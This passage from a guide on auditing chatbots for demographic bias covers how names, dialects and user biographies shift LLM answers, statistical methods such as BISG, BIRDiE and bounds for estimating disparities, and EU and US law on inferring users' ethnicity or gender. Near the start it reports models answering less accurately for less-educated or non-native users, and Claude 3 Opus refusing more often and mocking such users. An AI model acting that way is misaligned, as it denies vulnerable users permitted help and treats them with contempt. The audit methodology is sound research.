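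The two studies are more consistent than they sound, because they emphasise different measures. Kearney and colleagues counted the questions with a significant difference, however small. Their largest average salary difference between groups was just over $400, which is similar to what Neplenbroek and colleagues found. That is about half a percent of an $80,000 salary.

Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model would answer "yes", while Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the answer itself. If that probability is 80% for men and 82% for women, a large enough sample will show a statistically significant difference, but the most likely answer is "yes" for both. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show up.

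Some of the group differences may be due to the topics participants chose. The analysis adjusted for whether participants had been asked to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked, but not for the topic itself. Nearly all the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

The direction of the differences also varied. Kearney and colleagues found that older users got lower salary recommendations, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger users got slightly lower ones. Within the earlier study, the two models tended to favour opposite groups on legal questions. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume a disparity found in one model also exists in another.

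Larger differences appeared when researchers told the model about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone who had little education or was not a native English speaker.

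Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was both less educated and a non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, including imitations of broken English.

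These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The biographies were also unusually strong cues. A language model wrote many of them, and the researchers acknowledge that they may be caricatures that exaggerate the results. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but a chatbot that remembers details from earlier conversations could build up a similar description of the user.

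In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the type of cue matters. They used a first name, an earlier conversation, a dialect or an explicit label such as "Black male" to indicate that a user was Black or White. They asked three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts.

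For each question, they measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue. The type of cue affected these changes more than the group did. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but only about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. This suggests that the cues don't all convey the same thing, because if they did, a Black-sounding name and the label "Black" should have changed the same answers in the same way.

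Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of cue and similarly found that the disparities depended on the cue, with very explicit cues leading to larger differences than subtle ones. This helps explain why a study that tells the chatbot the user's background can find a large disparity when one based on ordinary conversations finds a small one.

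An auditor should therefore test the chatbot with the cues it receives in real use. If the chatbot receives only the messages, a test with explicit group labels will probably overstate how much its answers depend on the user's group. If it also receives a stored profile that includes the user's ethnicity, a test with only the conversations may miss an effect of ethnicity on its answers.

### When the model sees the user's name

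Some chatbots have access to the user's name, for example through saved memories. In 2024, OpenAI studied how users' names affect ChatGPT's responses. It called the subject first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot rather than someone the chatbot is asked to assess, such as a job applicant.

In a name-swap test, the auditor sends the same request twice, once with a typically feminine name and once with a typically masculine one, and compares the answers. Since a model's answers can vary by chance, the auditor has to repeat this over many requests. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a study of six language models on 66 tasks, with names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The study found subtle but systematic differences between the groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card covers whether the model works equally well for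 different speakers' voices.

This kind of test measures how the model responds to a perceived group. The auditor chooses the names, so the test doesn't require knowing anyone's true gender, and there are no labelling errors to correct.

But a name-swap test can't show whether the chatbot serves women worse overall. In the first version of the technical-chat example, women's success rate is 8 points lower because of differences in what people ask. The test finds no gap because it keeps the request the same and changes only the name, which has no effect on any answer.

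In the second version, the result depends on why women do worse in technical chats. If they ask about harder technical subjects, the test again detects nothing, although the true gap is 17 points. If the model gives worse technical answers to users with feminine names, rerunning the women's chats with masculine names raises their success rate from 67% to 76%. The name accounts for 9 of the 17 points and the topics for the other 8.

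The size of the effect also depends on whose chats the auditor uses. Rerunning the men's chats with feminine names lowers their success rate by 21 points, from 84% to 63%. That is more than the 9 points women actually lose, because more of the men's chats are technical. The average effect across all chats is 15 points. To measure the women's loss, the auditor has to know which chats are theirs, and so still needs self-reported or inferred gender.

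A name-swap test can also find a disadvantage when there is no overall gap. Suppose a feminine name lowers the success rate by 5 points on every request, but women ask easier questions, which raises their success rate by 5 points. Women and men then have the same overall success rate, but women still get worse answers to the same requests.

OpenAI notes several limits of its study. Not everyone shares their name, and other information probably affects the answers too. The study focused on English conversations and common US names, and it treated gender as binary. It therefore provides little evidence about how ChatGPT responds to, say, a Nigerian user with a Yoruba name.

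A chatbot can also pass a name-swap test and still react to other signs of a user's group. Tonneau and colleagues found almost no average difference between Black and White names, but often found one when they rewrote the same questions in African American Vernacular English. Many Black Americans don't use this dialect and some people who aren't Black do, so the result applies to users who write in it, not to Black users in general.

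## Correcting the estimates with self-reports, bounds and tests that need no inference

### Reversing the labelling errors

The most direct way to correct a measured disparity is to find out how often the labels are wrong and reverse the mixing between groups that the errors cause. The error rates have to come from a validation sample, as they do when correcting the user mix.

Take the chatbot that succeeds for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, with a method that mislabels 20% of each group at random. The auditor measures success rates of 76% and 64%, and the validation sample shows that 80% of the users with each label really belong to that group. If a and b are the true success rates, then

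0.8a + 0.2b = 76%

0.2a + 0.8b = 64%.

The only solution is a = 80% and b = 60%, so the auditor recovers the true gap of 20 points.

The corrected gap is less precise than the measured one because the correction divides both the measured 12 points and the standard error by 0.6. With 100 users under each label, the standard error grows from 6.4 to 10.7 points. The gap grows by the same factor, so it still falls just short of statistical significance. The error rates are also uncertain. If they come from 100 validated users with each label, the corrected gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 25 points, even if the measured 12 points is exact.

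These equations hold only if the chatbot serves a group's mislabelled members as well as it serves the rest, which it doesn't in the second technical-chat example. The true success rates there are 84% for men and 67% for women, a gap of 17 points. The auditor measures 81% and 70%, a gap of 11 points, with 30% of the users under each label belonging to the other group. Solving the equations gives 89% and 62%, a gap of about 28 points. The correction has turned an underestimate into an overestimate, and the corrected rates look plausible. In the lending example, the same correction gives approval rates of 175% and −75%, which the auditor would see are impossible.

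The auditor can solve this problem if the validation sample also records whether the chatbot succeeded. In the technical-chat example, women make up 22% of the users labelled "man" for whom the chatbot succeeded, but 63% of those for whom it failed. Using separate labelling error rates for successes and failures, the auditor assigns to women 180 of the 810 successes labelled "man" and 490 of the 700 labelled "woman". This gives the correct success rate for women, 670 out of 1,000, or 67%. However, the sample has to contain enough failures to estimate the labelling error rates among them, which is difficult if the chatbot rarely fails.

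### The range of gaps that fit the data

An operator without a validation sample usually has two separate sources of data: logs that link names to outcomes, and a census or name table that links names to groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that two such sources generally can't determine the disparity, no matter how many people they cover.

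To see why, consider 100 users with names on a list A, 90 of them women and 10 men. The chatbot succeeds for 62 of the 100. The auditor knows these totals but not how many of the 62 are women. The number could be as low as 52, if the chatbot succeeded for all ten men, or as high as 62, if it succeeded for none of them.

In general, if a share p of the people with some proxy value belong to a group and a share q of them succeed, the share who belong to the group and succeed lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). The two limits coincide only if p or q is 0 or 1, meaning that the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome. In the original lending example, the neighbourhood perfectly predicts the outcome, so the data fit only the true gap of 40 points.

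For two groups, Kallus and colleagues show that adding up these limits over all the proxy values gives the exact range of possible disparities. Here is the calculation for a chatbot with two lists of names, which succeeds for 60% of women and 80% of men:

| | Women | Men | Successes | Fewest possible successes for women | Most possible successes for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 90 | 10 | 62 | 52 | 62 |
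| List B | 10 | 90 | 78 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 140 | 52 | 72 |

Women could have as few as 52 of the 140 successes, which would leave men with 88 and put them 36 points ahead, or as many as 72, which would leave men with 68 and put them 4 points behind. The true gap is 20 points, but the data are consistent with any gap in this range, including none. The range is this wide even though the names indicate gender correctly 90% of the time, and a million more users wouldn't narrow it.

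Ranges from real data can be just as wide. Kallus and colleagues computed them for 14,903 US mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both as the proxy for race. Every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but also zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges. They couldn't test BISG itself, because the public mortgage data leave out surnames.

A second test used stronger proxies and gave a more useful answer. They examined an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using data on 4,891 patients. The proxies were genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. The range was narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recognised a smaller share of Asian patients than of other patients. A chatbot operator is unlikely to have proxies this strong.

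Rare failures are a particular problem for this method. If a chatbot fails 3% of the users on list A and 1% of those on list B, the data are consistent with every failure being a woman's or every failure being a man's. The range therefore runs from a 4-point gap against women to a 4-point gap against men.

### Narrower bounds in a study of tax audits

An auditor can narrow the range by making an assumption about how the errors arise. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues did this for US tax audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). The US tax agency, the IRS, doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with BIFSG, which uses first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their data covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000.

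They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, with the weighted estimator and with a regression of audits on the probabilities. If D is the true gap, Y is 1 for an audited taxpayer, B is 1 for a Black taxpayer, and b is the predicted probability of being Black, then in a large sample

weighted gap = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression gap = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same predicted probability. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher predicted probability. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them.

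Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. For example, Black Americans with more distinctive names tend to have lower incomes, and audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range. The researchers also checked the signs by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race. Both were positive, with p < 0.01.

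The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers by the weighted estimate, and 1.34 points higher by the regression. Because the overall audit rate was only about 0.5%, these estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The ranges from Kallus and colleagues' method didn't show which group the IRS audited more, probably because audits are so rare.

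The gap was largest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, at 1.95 to 2.89 points. The researchers traced much of it to the agency's choice to target overclaimed credits in its main audit program for these claimants. In simulations, Black claimants would have been audited less often than others if the algorithm had targeted the most unpaid tax of any kind.

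The bounds are less reliable for people who didn't claim the credit. Elzayn and colleagues couldn't confirm the sign of the second covariance for this group, and in the North Carolina data the true gap slightly exceeded the regression estimate, which was meant to be its upper limit.

For the chatbot with two lists of names, this method gives estimates of 13 and 20 points if success depends on gender, and the true gap is 20. If success depends on the name, the estimates are 16 and 25 points and the true gap is 16. In both cases the range between the estimates includes the true gap and is much narrower than the 40-point range above.

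But the method can fail badly when the covariances have opposite signs. In the version of the lending example where B is actually ahead by 14 points, the weighted estimate puts A ahead by 11 and the regression puts A ahead by 70. An operator therefore needs some self-reports linked to outcomes to use these bounds safely, though fewer than it would need to measure the gap directly, because it only has to establish the signs.

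### Using surnames in place of a validation sample

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), a method that gives a single estimate without a validation sample. BIRDiE assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. For example, among White voters in the same area, those named Smith must be as likely as those named Thomas to register as Democrats.

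Under this assumption, surnames can serve as the labels in the equations above. Suppose that in one county, 90% of the users with one surname are Black and the rest are White, and the chatbot succeeds for 62% of them. For a second surname, 20% of the users are Black and 80% are White, and the chatbot succeeds for 76% of them. If b and w are the success rates for Black and White users, then 0.9b + 0.1w = 62% and 0.2b + 0.8w = 76%, which gives b = 60% and w = 80%.

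Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE fits one statistical model to all the surnames together. It starts from the BISG probabilities and estimates each group's failure rate, then uses each person's outcome to update that person's probabilities. Suppose the chatbot fails a user who has a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being White. If the estimated failure rates are 40% for Black users and 20% for White users, the probability that the user is Black rises to 67%. BIRDiE repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

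McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with the weighted estimator, 32.5 with labels and 48.5 with BIRDiE. More precise locations improved the results only slightly, which is encouraging for a chatbot operator without street addresses, though the coarsest location tested was still a county.

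Two later papers adapt the method to cases where less is known. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) uses an ordinary regression and suggests predicting race from surnames alone when location would bias the result. This makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right in a large enough sample. Chasalow and colleagues combined BIRDiE with their surname lists and got nearly the same disparities as with Census name tables, so the approach may also work in countries without such tables.

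### Whether the surname assumption suits a chatbot

BIRDiE's assumption fails if the name directly affects the chatbot's response. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who reads job applications. If the manager sees the names, the names may affect the decision directly, and BIRDiE can be wrong. The weighted estimator is then right if the auditor predicts race from everything the manager saw. If someone removes the names first, BIRDiE's assumption is plausible.

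A chatbot can be in either position. When the operator passes the account name to the model, the model may give worse answers to people with certain names. The weighted estimator can also be biased, because the model sees the messages as well as the name, and BISG doesn't use the messages. To meet the weighted estimator's condition, the auditor would need accurate probabilities of race given both the name and the whole conversation.

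Hiding the name from the model removes the name's direct effect but may not be enough, because surnames also indicate national origin within a broad racial group. Among Asian users, people named Nguyen may write in Vietnamese more often than people named Gupta, and the chatbot may be worse in Vietnamese. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer origin groups and adjusting for them. If the estimate hardly changes, the assumption is more credible.

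The operator can at least test the direct effect of names by running the same requests with and without the name. If the success rates stay the same, the operator can rule out one of the ways BIRDiE could fail. If they change, an estimate that assumes names have no direct effect is unsuitable.

### Learning from outcomes as well as names

An auditor can learn how outcomes relate to race from people whose race is known, instead of assuming how surnames relate to outcomes. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) treat the outcome as one more clue to a person's race. If lenders reject Black applicants more often, for instance, a rejection makes it more likely that the applicant is Black.

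This may sound circular, but it resembles the use of separate error rates for successes and failures. The method needs labelled data that include the outcome. It then predicts each group's share among the successes and among the failures, and works backwards to the group's success rate:

P(success | group) = P(group | success) × P(success) / P(group).

The result is right if the average predicted probability matches the group's true share both among the successes and among the failures. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call this mean consistency. Ordinary BISG probabilities can be right on average across everyone and still fail this test.

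They tested one version on about 1.46 million mortgage applications from five states, and it estimated approval rates more accurately than BISG for all four racial groups. Another version closely estimated the racial make-up of North Carolina's political parties. The conditions were favourable, because they trained the models on a random 70% of the mortgage records and half of the voter records. A chatbot operator would have self-reports from perhaps a few per cent of its users, who would be volunteers.

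The labelled data must also concern the same outcome. A model trained on mortgage rejections can't reveal which users a chatbot refuses to help, and an update to the chatbot could change the relationship the model learned.

### Asking a random sample of users

If enough users state their group, the auditor can compare outcomes directly. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and success rates near 80%, the standard error of the gap is

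√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.8 points,

so the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Halving it would take four times as many people.

Small groups require large surveys. If a group forms 5% of users, the auditor needs about 20,000 random respondents to get 1,000 members. Comparing those 1,000 with the other 19,000 gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If only 14% of people answer, as in the survey of scholars by Lockhart and colleagues, the operator has to invite about 143,000 people.

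Inferred groups can reduce the number of people the operator needs to survey. The operator could invite more of the users whose names suggest they belong to the small group, then weight each answer to account for how likely that person was to be invited. The comparison still uses the groups that people report, so wrong guesses from names make it less precise but don't bias it. The operator must also invite some users with other names, or it would miss members whose names aren't distinctive.

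Non-response is harder to deal with than sample size. Suppose the chatbot succeeds for 80% of group A and 70% of group B, and the survey response rate is 10% among members of B whom the chatbot has failed and 20% among everyone else. Among respondents, the success rate is 80% for A and 82% for B, so a 10-point disadvantage appears as a small advantage. If the groups are equally large, weighting the answers so that successes and failures match the full logs still puts B ahead by about 3 points, because users whom the chatbot has failed are less likely to respond if they belong to B.

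About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have answered its voluntary survey on race and ethnicity. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, report that results from these members don't generalise to the rest, because different types of members choose to answer for different reasons. LinkedIn tried giving more weight to respondents who resembled non-respondents. According to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, the weighted results showed the correct direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate accurately, and each AI system would have needed its own adjustment.

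A short question shown to randomly chosen users during a chat would probably get more answers than an optional settings page. Reminders to a random subset of those who don't answer would help more, because the auditor could then check whether outcomes differ between late and early respondents.

### Linking groups and outcomes without exposing them

Some people may decline to answer because they don't want the company to store their ethnicity next to their account. Encryption can reduce this risk. LinkedIn's system splits the data between its Responsible AI team, which handles the demographic data, and a product team, which holds the outcomes:

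1. The Responsible AI team computes BISG probabilities and combines them with the survey answers, after randomly changing some of the answers.
2. The two teams each encrypt the member IDs with their own key. The result is the same in whichever order they apply the keys, so they can match records without seeing whose they are.
3. The Responsible AI team multiplies the product team's encrypted outcomes by the probabilities and adds them up, without decrypting them.
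4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data on individual members.

The random changes protect survey respondents because nobody can tell whether a particular answer is real. With k categories, the system keeps the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), where a smaller ε means more privacy. With six categories and ε = 2, it would keep about 60% of the answers.

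These errors are unrelated to the outcome by design, unlike the errors of a name tool. An auditor who used only randomly changed self-reports could therefore safely correct for the errors with the equations at the start of this section. But changing 20% of the answers in a two-group survey makes the estimates less precise, so the auditor needs nearly three times as many respondents to compensate.

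Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn has used the system to test two of its ranking systems, so this kind of linkage is practical for a large company. But the system computes weighted averages, so its results can have the weighted estimator's usual bias, which encryption doesn't remove. Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain that LinkedIn lets members opt out, which could leave some groups less well covered.

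Airbnb's Project Lighthouse compares how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races. An outside partner estimates race, and safeguards make individual guests hard to single out. Meta's system for checking who sees its ads uses BISG, as LinkedIn's does, but it has outside parties collect encrypted survey answers and adds the random noise to the final totals instead of to each answer.

A chatbot operator could combine parts of these designs by having an outside organisation ask a random sample of users which group they belong to. The operator would supply encrypted outcomes and receive only the totals. It would not need to infer anyone's group, but users would still have to trust the arrangement enough to answer.

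### Tests with chosen names and dialects

Auditors don't need to infer users' groups for tests that use chosen names, like the name-swap test from OpenAI's work on first-person fairness, or for tests that rewrite a question in another dialect. Bogen points out that such tests can find problems before a system affects anyone, for instance by giving a résumé scanner fictional names that are common in different communities.

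These tests also need fewer observations than a comparison of users, because each request serves as its own control and differences in difficulty cancel out. If changing the name alters the outcome of 6% of requests, 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for two separate groups of 1,000 users.

The auditor has to choose cues that vary only in the intended way. A name can suggest social class or age as well as ethnicity, so using many names per group is better than using one or two. Rewriting a question in a dialect may also make it less clear, and a worse answer might then reflect the rewriting. Asking speakers of the dialect to check the wording reduces this risk.

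Even a well-designed test shows only how the model reacts to the cue, not whether the chatbot serves a group worse overall.

### Panels and donated histories

An outside researcher can't sample an operator's users but can recruit people who state their group and share their chats. For example, the researcher could grade the chatbot's answers in chat histories like those that Zaman and Garimella collected, then compare the grades by gender.

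The number of donors limits how small a gap such a study can detect. With one graded answer from each of 360 women and 697 men, and a success rate near 80%, the margin of error for the gender gap is about 5 percentage points. Only 59 donors are aged 45 or over, so the margin for comparing them with younger donors is more than 10 points. Grading more chats per person helps, but less than adding people, because one person's chats tend to resemble each other.

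Donors are volunteers, so a gap among them may not exist among all users. They may also delete embarrassing chats before sharing. A panel of people recruited at random and followed over time would be more representative, and it could include people who stopped using the chatbot because it served them badly. An operator can't learn from its own logs what those people would have needed.

### Choosing a method

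The right method depends on the question and on who is asking it:

| Audit question | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot serve one group of its users worse overall? | A random sample of users who state their group | A high response rate, and outcomes for the same users |
| How large could the gap be if the operator can't ask enough users? | The weighted and regression estimates as bounds | Accurate probabilities, and evidence that both covariances have the same sign |
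| What is the gap if names have no effect of their own? | BIRDiE | Names that the model doesn't see or react to |
| Do the names and outcomes alone prove that a gap exists? | The full range of Kallus and colleagues | A very strong proxy |
| Does the model treat the same request differently when the name or dialect changes? | A controlled test | Access to the model and realistic requests |
| Can an outsider find a gap in real conversations? | A panel or donated histories | Many volunteers, and a way to grade answers |

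An operator would usually do best to start with a controlled test, which is cheap and shows whether names directly affect the answers. The operator could then spend most of its budget on a random sample of self-reports linked to outcomes. For groups too small to measure this way, it can use the same sample to check whether the covariances have the same sign and how far off the inferred probabilities are, and then calculate bounds from its full logs.

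## Whether inferring demographics is lawful and legitimate

An operator that can estimate its users' demographic groups may not be allowed to, or may decide that it shouldn't. European law restricts inferring ethnicity much more than inferring gender. US rules on inference mostly cover particular industries, such as lending, hiring and insurance.

### Inferred traits under European data protection law

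The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. The list in Article 9, quoted in Bräutigam's *What is in a name?*, includes data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age aren't on the list.

In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in Case C-184/20 that data revealing a sensitive trait only indirectly still fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, for publication online. A partner's name can indicate someone's sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes the ruling as a very broad interpretation of the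 GDPR.

Under a later ruling, an order for medicines can be sensitive health data even if the seller didn't mean to collect such data, and even if the customer may have been buying for someone else, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*. By the same reasoning, an operator that predicts ethnicity from names probably can't avoid Article 9 just because many of its labels are wrong.

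It is less clear whether a surname is sensitive before anyone infers anything from it. Taken literally, the rulings could cover almost any customer list, since a name like Nguyen indicates ethnicity. An operator should at least assume that Article 9 applies once it starts predicting ethnicity.

Sorting first names into masculine and feminine, as OpenAI does, usually falls outside Article 9. The operator still needs a legal basis, because names are personal data. Inferred gender can become sensitive when combined with other data. If an operator infers that a user is a man and his messages mention having a husband, the two facts together reveal his sexual orientation.

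Asking users is often the simplest lawful way to learn their ethnicity, because the GDPR allows processing this data with explicit consent. The rules may change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that EU member states agreed their position on a reform of data law on October 21, 2026. They want to make more personal data available for AI training, but the reform isn't law yet.

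### The AI Act's exception for bias detection

The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to process sensitive data in order to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this permission to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models, which would include a general chatbot. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

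The new Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only if strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Worse medical answers for one ethnic group would probably qualify, but worse help with debugging might not. The regulation's own example is a tool that assesses applications for public permits or licences. The article doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

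The operator also has to meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- The operator limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls who can see them.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
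- The operator records why it needed sensitive data.

The condition about other data favours tests with fictional names. An operator that wants to know whether its model reacts to Turkish names can test it with invented users. It would need sensitive data only to find out whether the chatbot serves its actual Turkish users worse.

The ban on access by other parties could rule out some common ways of inferring ethnicity. An operator that sends surnames to a commercial classifier or another company's language model may be giving that company access to sensitive data. Running the tool on the operator's own servers would be safer. The ban may also prevent an operator from having an outside partner estimate users' groups, as Airbnb does, unless the users consent. The text doesn't specify whether a contractor working on the operator's instructions counts as another party.

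According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that processing under the exception remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

### Faces and voices

Article 9 of the GDPR lists biometric data as a special category only when someone uses them to uniquely identify a person. The AI Act's definition of biometric data, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has no such limit. It covers personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images.

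A tool that predicts gender from profile photos is probably a "biometric categorisation system" under the AI Act, even if it identifies nobody. The Act exempts tools that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, but an audit is unlikely to meet that test. Tools that use only names fall outside the definition.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The 2026 amendment left this ban in place, and Article 4a creates no exception to it. An operator that predicted users' race from their photos would probably break the law, even if it did so only for an audit. The ban doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired image datasets, but relying on this to label individual users would be risky.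 Gender and age aren't on the list of banned inferences.

### US rules for lenders, employers and insurers

The best-known regulatory use of inferred race in the US is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2013 case against Ally, a car-loan lender. The bureau relied on BISG and, together with the Justice Department, ordered Ally to pay $98 million, including $80 million to borrowers. Xin and colleagues list similar cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota in 2015 and 2016.

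Republican staff of a House committee attacked the bureau's method as "junk science" in 2015. The critics were partly right, since BISG can exaggerate racial gaps in lending, but an exaggerated estimate doesn't mean there was no gap. Dong and Wang note that some of the critics also wanted to limit the bureau's power to act against discrimination.

Federal agencies have since pulled back from this kind of enforcement. An executive order in April 2025 directed them to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion rejected the EEOC's reading of the Civil Rights Act. Neither forbids companies from estimating their users' demographics, but both reduce the pressure to do so.

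New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity but, under the city's guidance, can't use inferred data for this. If too few candidates have given this information, the auditor can use test data instead.

Insurance regulators have been more open to inference. Colorado's 2023 draft would have required life insurers to run its regression test every year, with race inferred by BIFSG. If a gap was statistically significant and large enough, the insurer would have had to test which of its data sources contributed to it. Insurers would have run these checks themselves, unlike in the Ally case, where a regulator used inference to investigate a company after the fact.

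In June 2024, the life insurers' trade association proposed a looser test that would adjust for the output of the insurer's own model. That adjustment could hide the problem the test is meant to find. Suppose a model gives Black applicants worse risk scores and the insurer sets prices from those scores alone. Black and White applicants with the same score would pay the same price, so the adjusted test would show no gap even if the scores were unfair.

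In a July 2024 circular letter, New York State's insurance regulator encouraged insurers to test for such gaps but left the method to them. It doesn't expect insurers to collect more data on race for this purpose, and it allows them to infer race with accepted statistical methods.

Most of these US rules don't apply to a general chatbot:

| Rule | Position on inferred groups | Does it reach a general chatbot? |
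|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Restricts inferring ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation | Yes, for users in the EU |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Allows sensitive data for bias detection, under strict conditions | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans inferring race and some other traits from biometric data | Yes, if the operator analyses faces or voices |
| US fair-lending law | Regulators have used inferred race in enforcement | Only if a lender uses it for credit decisions |
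| New York City's hiring audits | Auditors can't use inferred data | Only if an employer uses it to screen candidates |
| Colorado's 2023 draft | Would have required inferred race | No, only life insurers |
| New York State's circular letter | Allows inferred race | No, only insurers |

The US rules in the table neither require nor forbid the operator of a general chatbot to infer its users' ethnicity. State privacy laws may still limit such inference, since several treat racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data.

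### The dispute over guessing people's groups

The main argument for inferring demographics is that discrimination often goes undetected without group data. Dong and Wang, who focus on gender, give the example of the US pay gap. In 2024, women earned 85% of what men earned, a figure nobody could have calculated without data on workers' gender.

They also describe a woman who walks into a computer science conference and feels that nearly everyone there is a man. She doesn't know how the others identify and may be wrong about some of them, but her sense of being in a small minority can still be justified. If researchers rejected every estimate based on perceived gender, they would also have to dismiss experiences like hers.

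Misgendering is the most direct objection to inferring gender from names. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) argues that the practice frequently misgenders transgender people and erases nonbinary people, which can harm their dignity and autonomy. It also cites a study in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who changed their name chose a gender-neutral one. A tool that infers gender from names would probably leave these people unclassified or assign them to a group they had tried to avoid.

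An audit that publishes only totals probably does much less harm than a product that displays its guess of a user's gender, because the chatbot never addresses anyone by the wrong gender. But Dong and Wang think that even a correct, private guess is a problem, because it treats gender as something other people can determine. The totals also leave out nonbinary users, so the operator may forget about them.

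Another objection is that inference reinforces fixed categories. A name table repeats its wrong assumptions until its developer updates it, whereas a person can learn from being corrected. Some transgender people have used gender classifiers to check whether others would see them as the gender they present. Dong and Wang point out that these users have to adapt to the classifier's boundary between "man" and "woman" and can't change it.

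Gautam and colleagues criticise researchers for applying US racial categories in places where people don't use them. A chatbot audit that grouped all users in India as "Asian" would miss differences in caste, religion and language.

Finally, an operator can reuse demographic inferences for purposes other than auditing. Health researchers developed BISG, but advertisers can use it to target individuals. A chatbot operator that labels its users for an audit creates profiles that its advertising team might want. Labels for persecuted ethnic or religious groups are especially dangerous because a government could demand them or a hacker could steal them.

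### Legitimate predictions and valid measurements

Dong and Wang think both sides are partly right. They separate whether a prediction is legitimate from whether a measurement based on it is valid. In their view, a gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and every such prediction does so to some degree. A measurement is valid if it supports the claim it is used to make.

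Their examples show that the two can come apart:

| | Valid measurement | Invalid measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gender (legitimate) | The gender pay gap | Discrimination by online recruiters |
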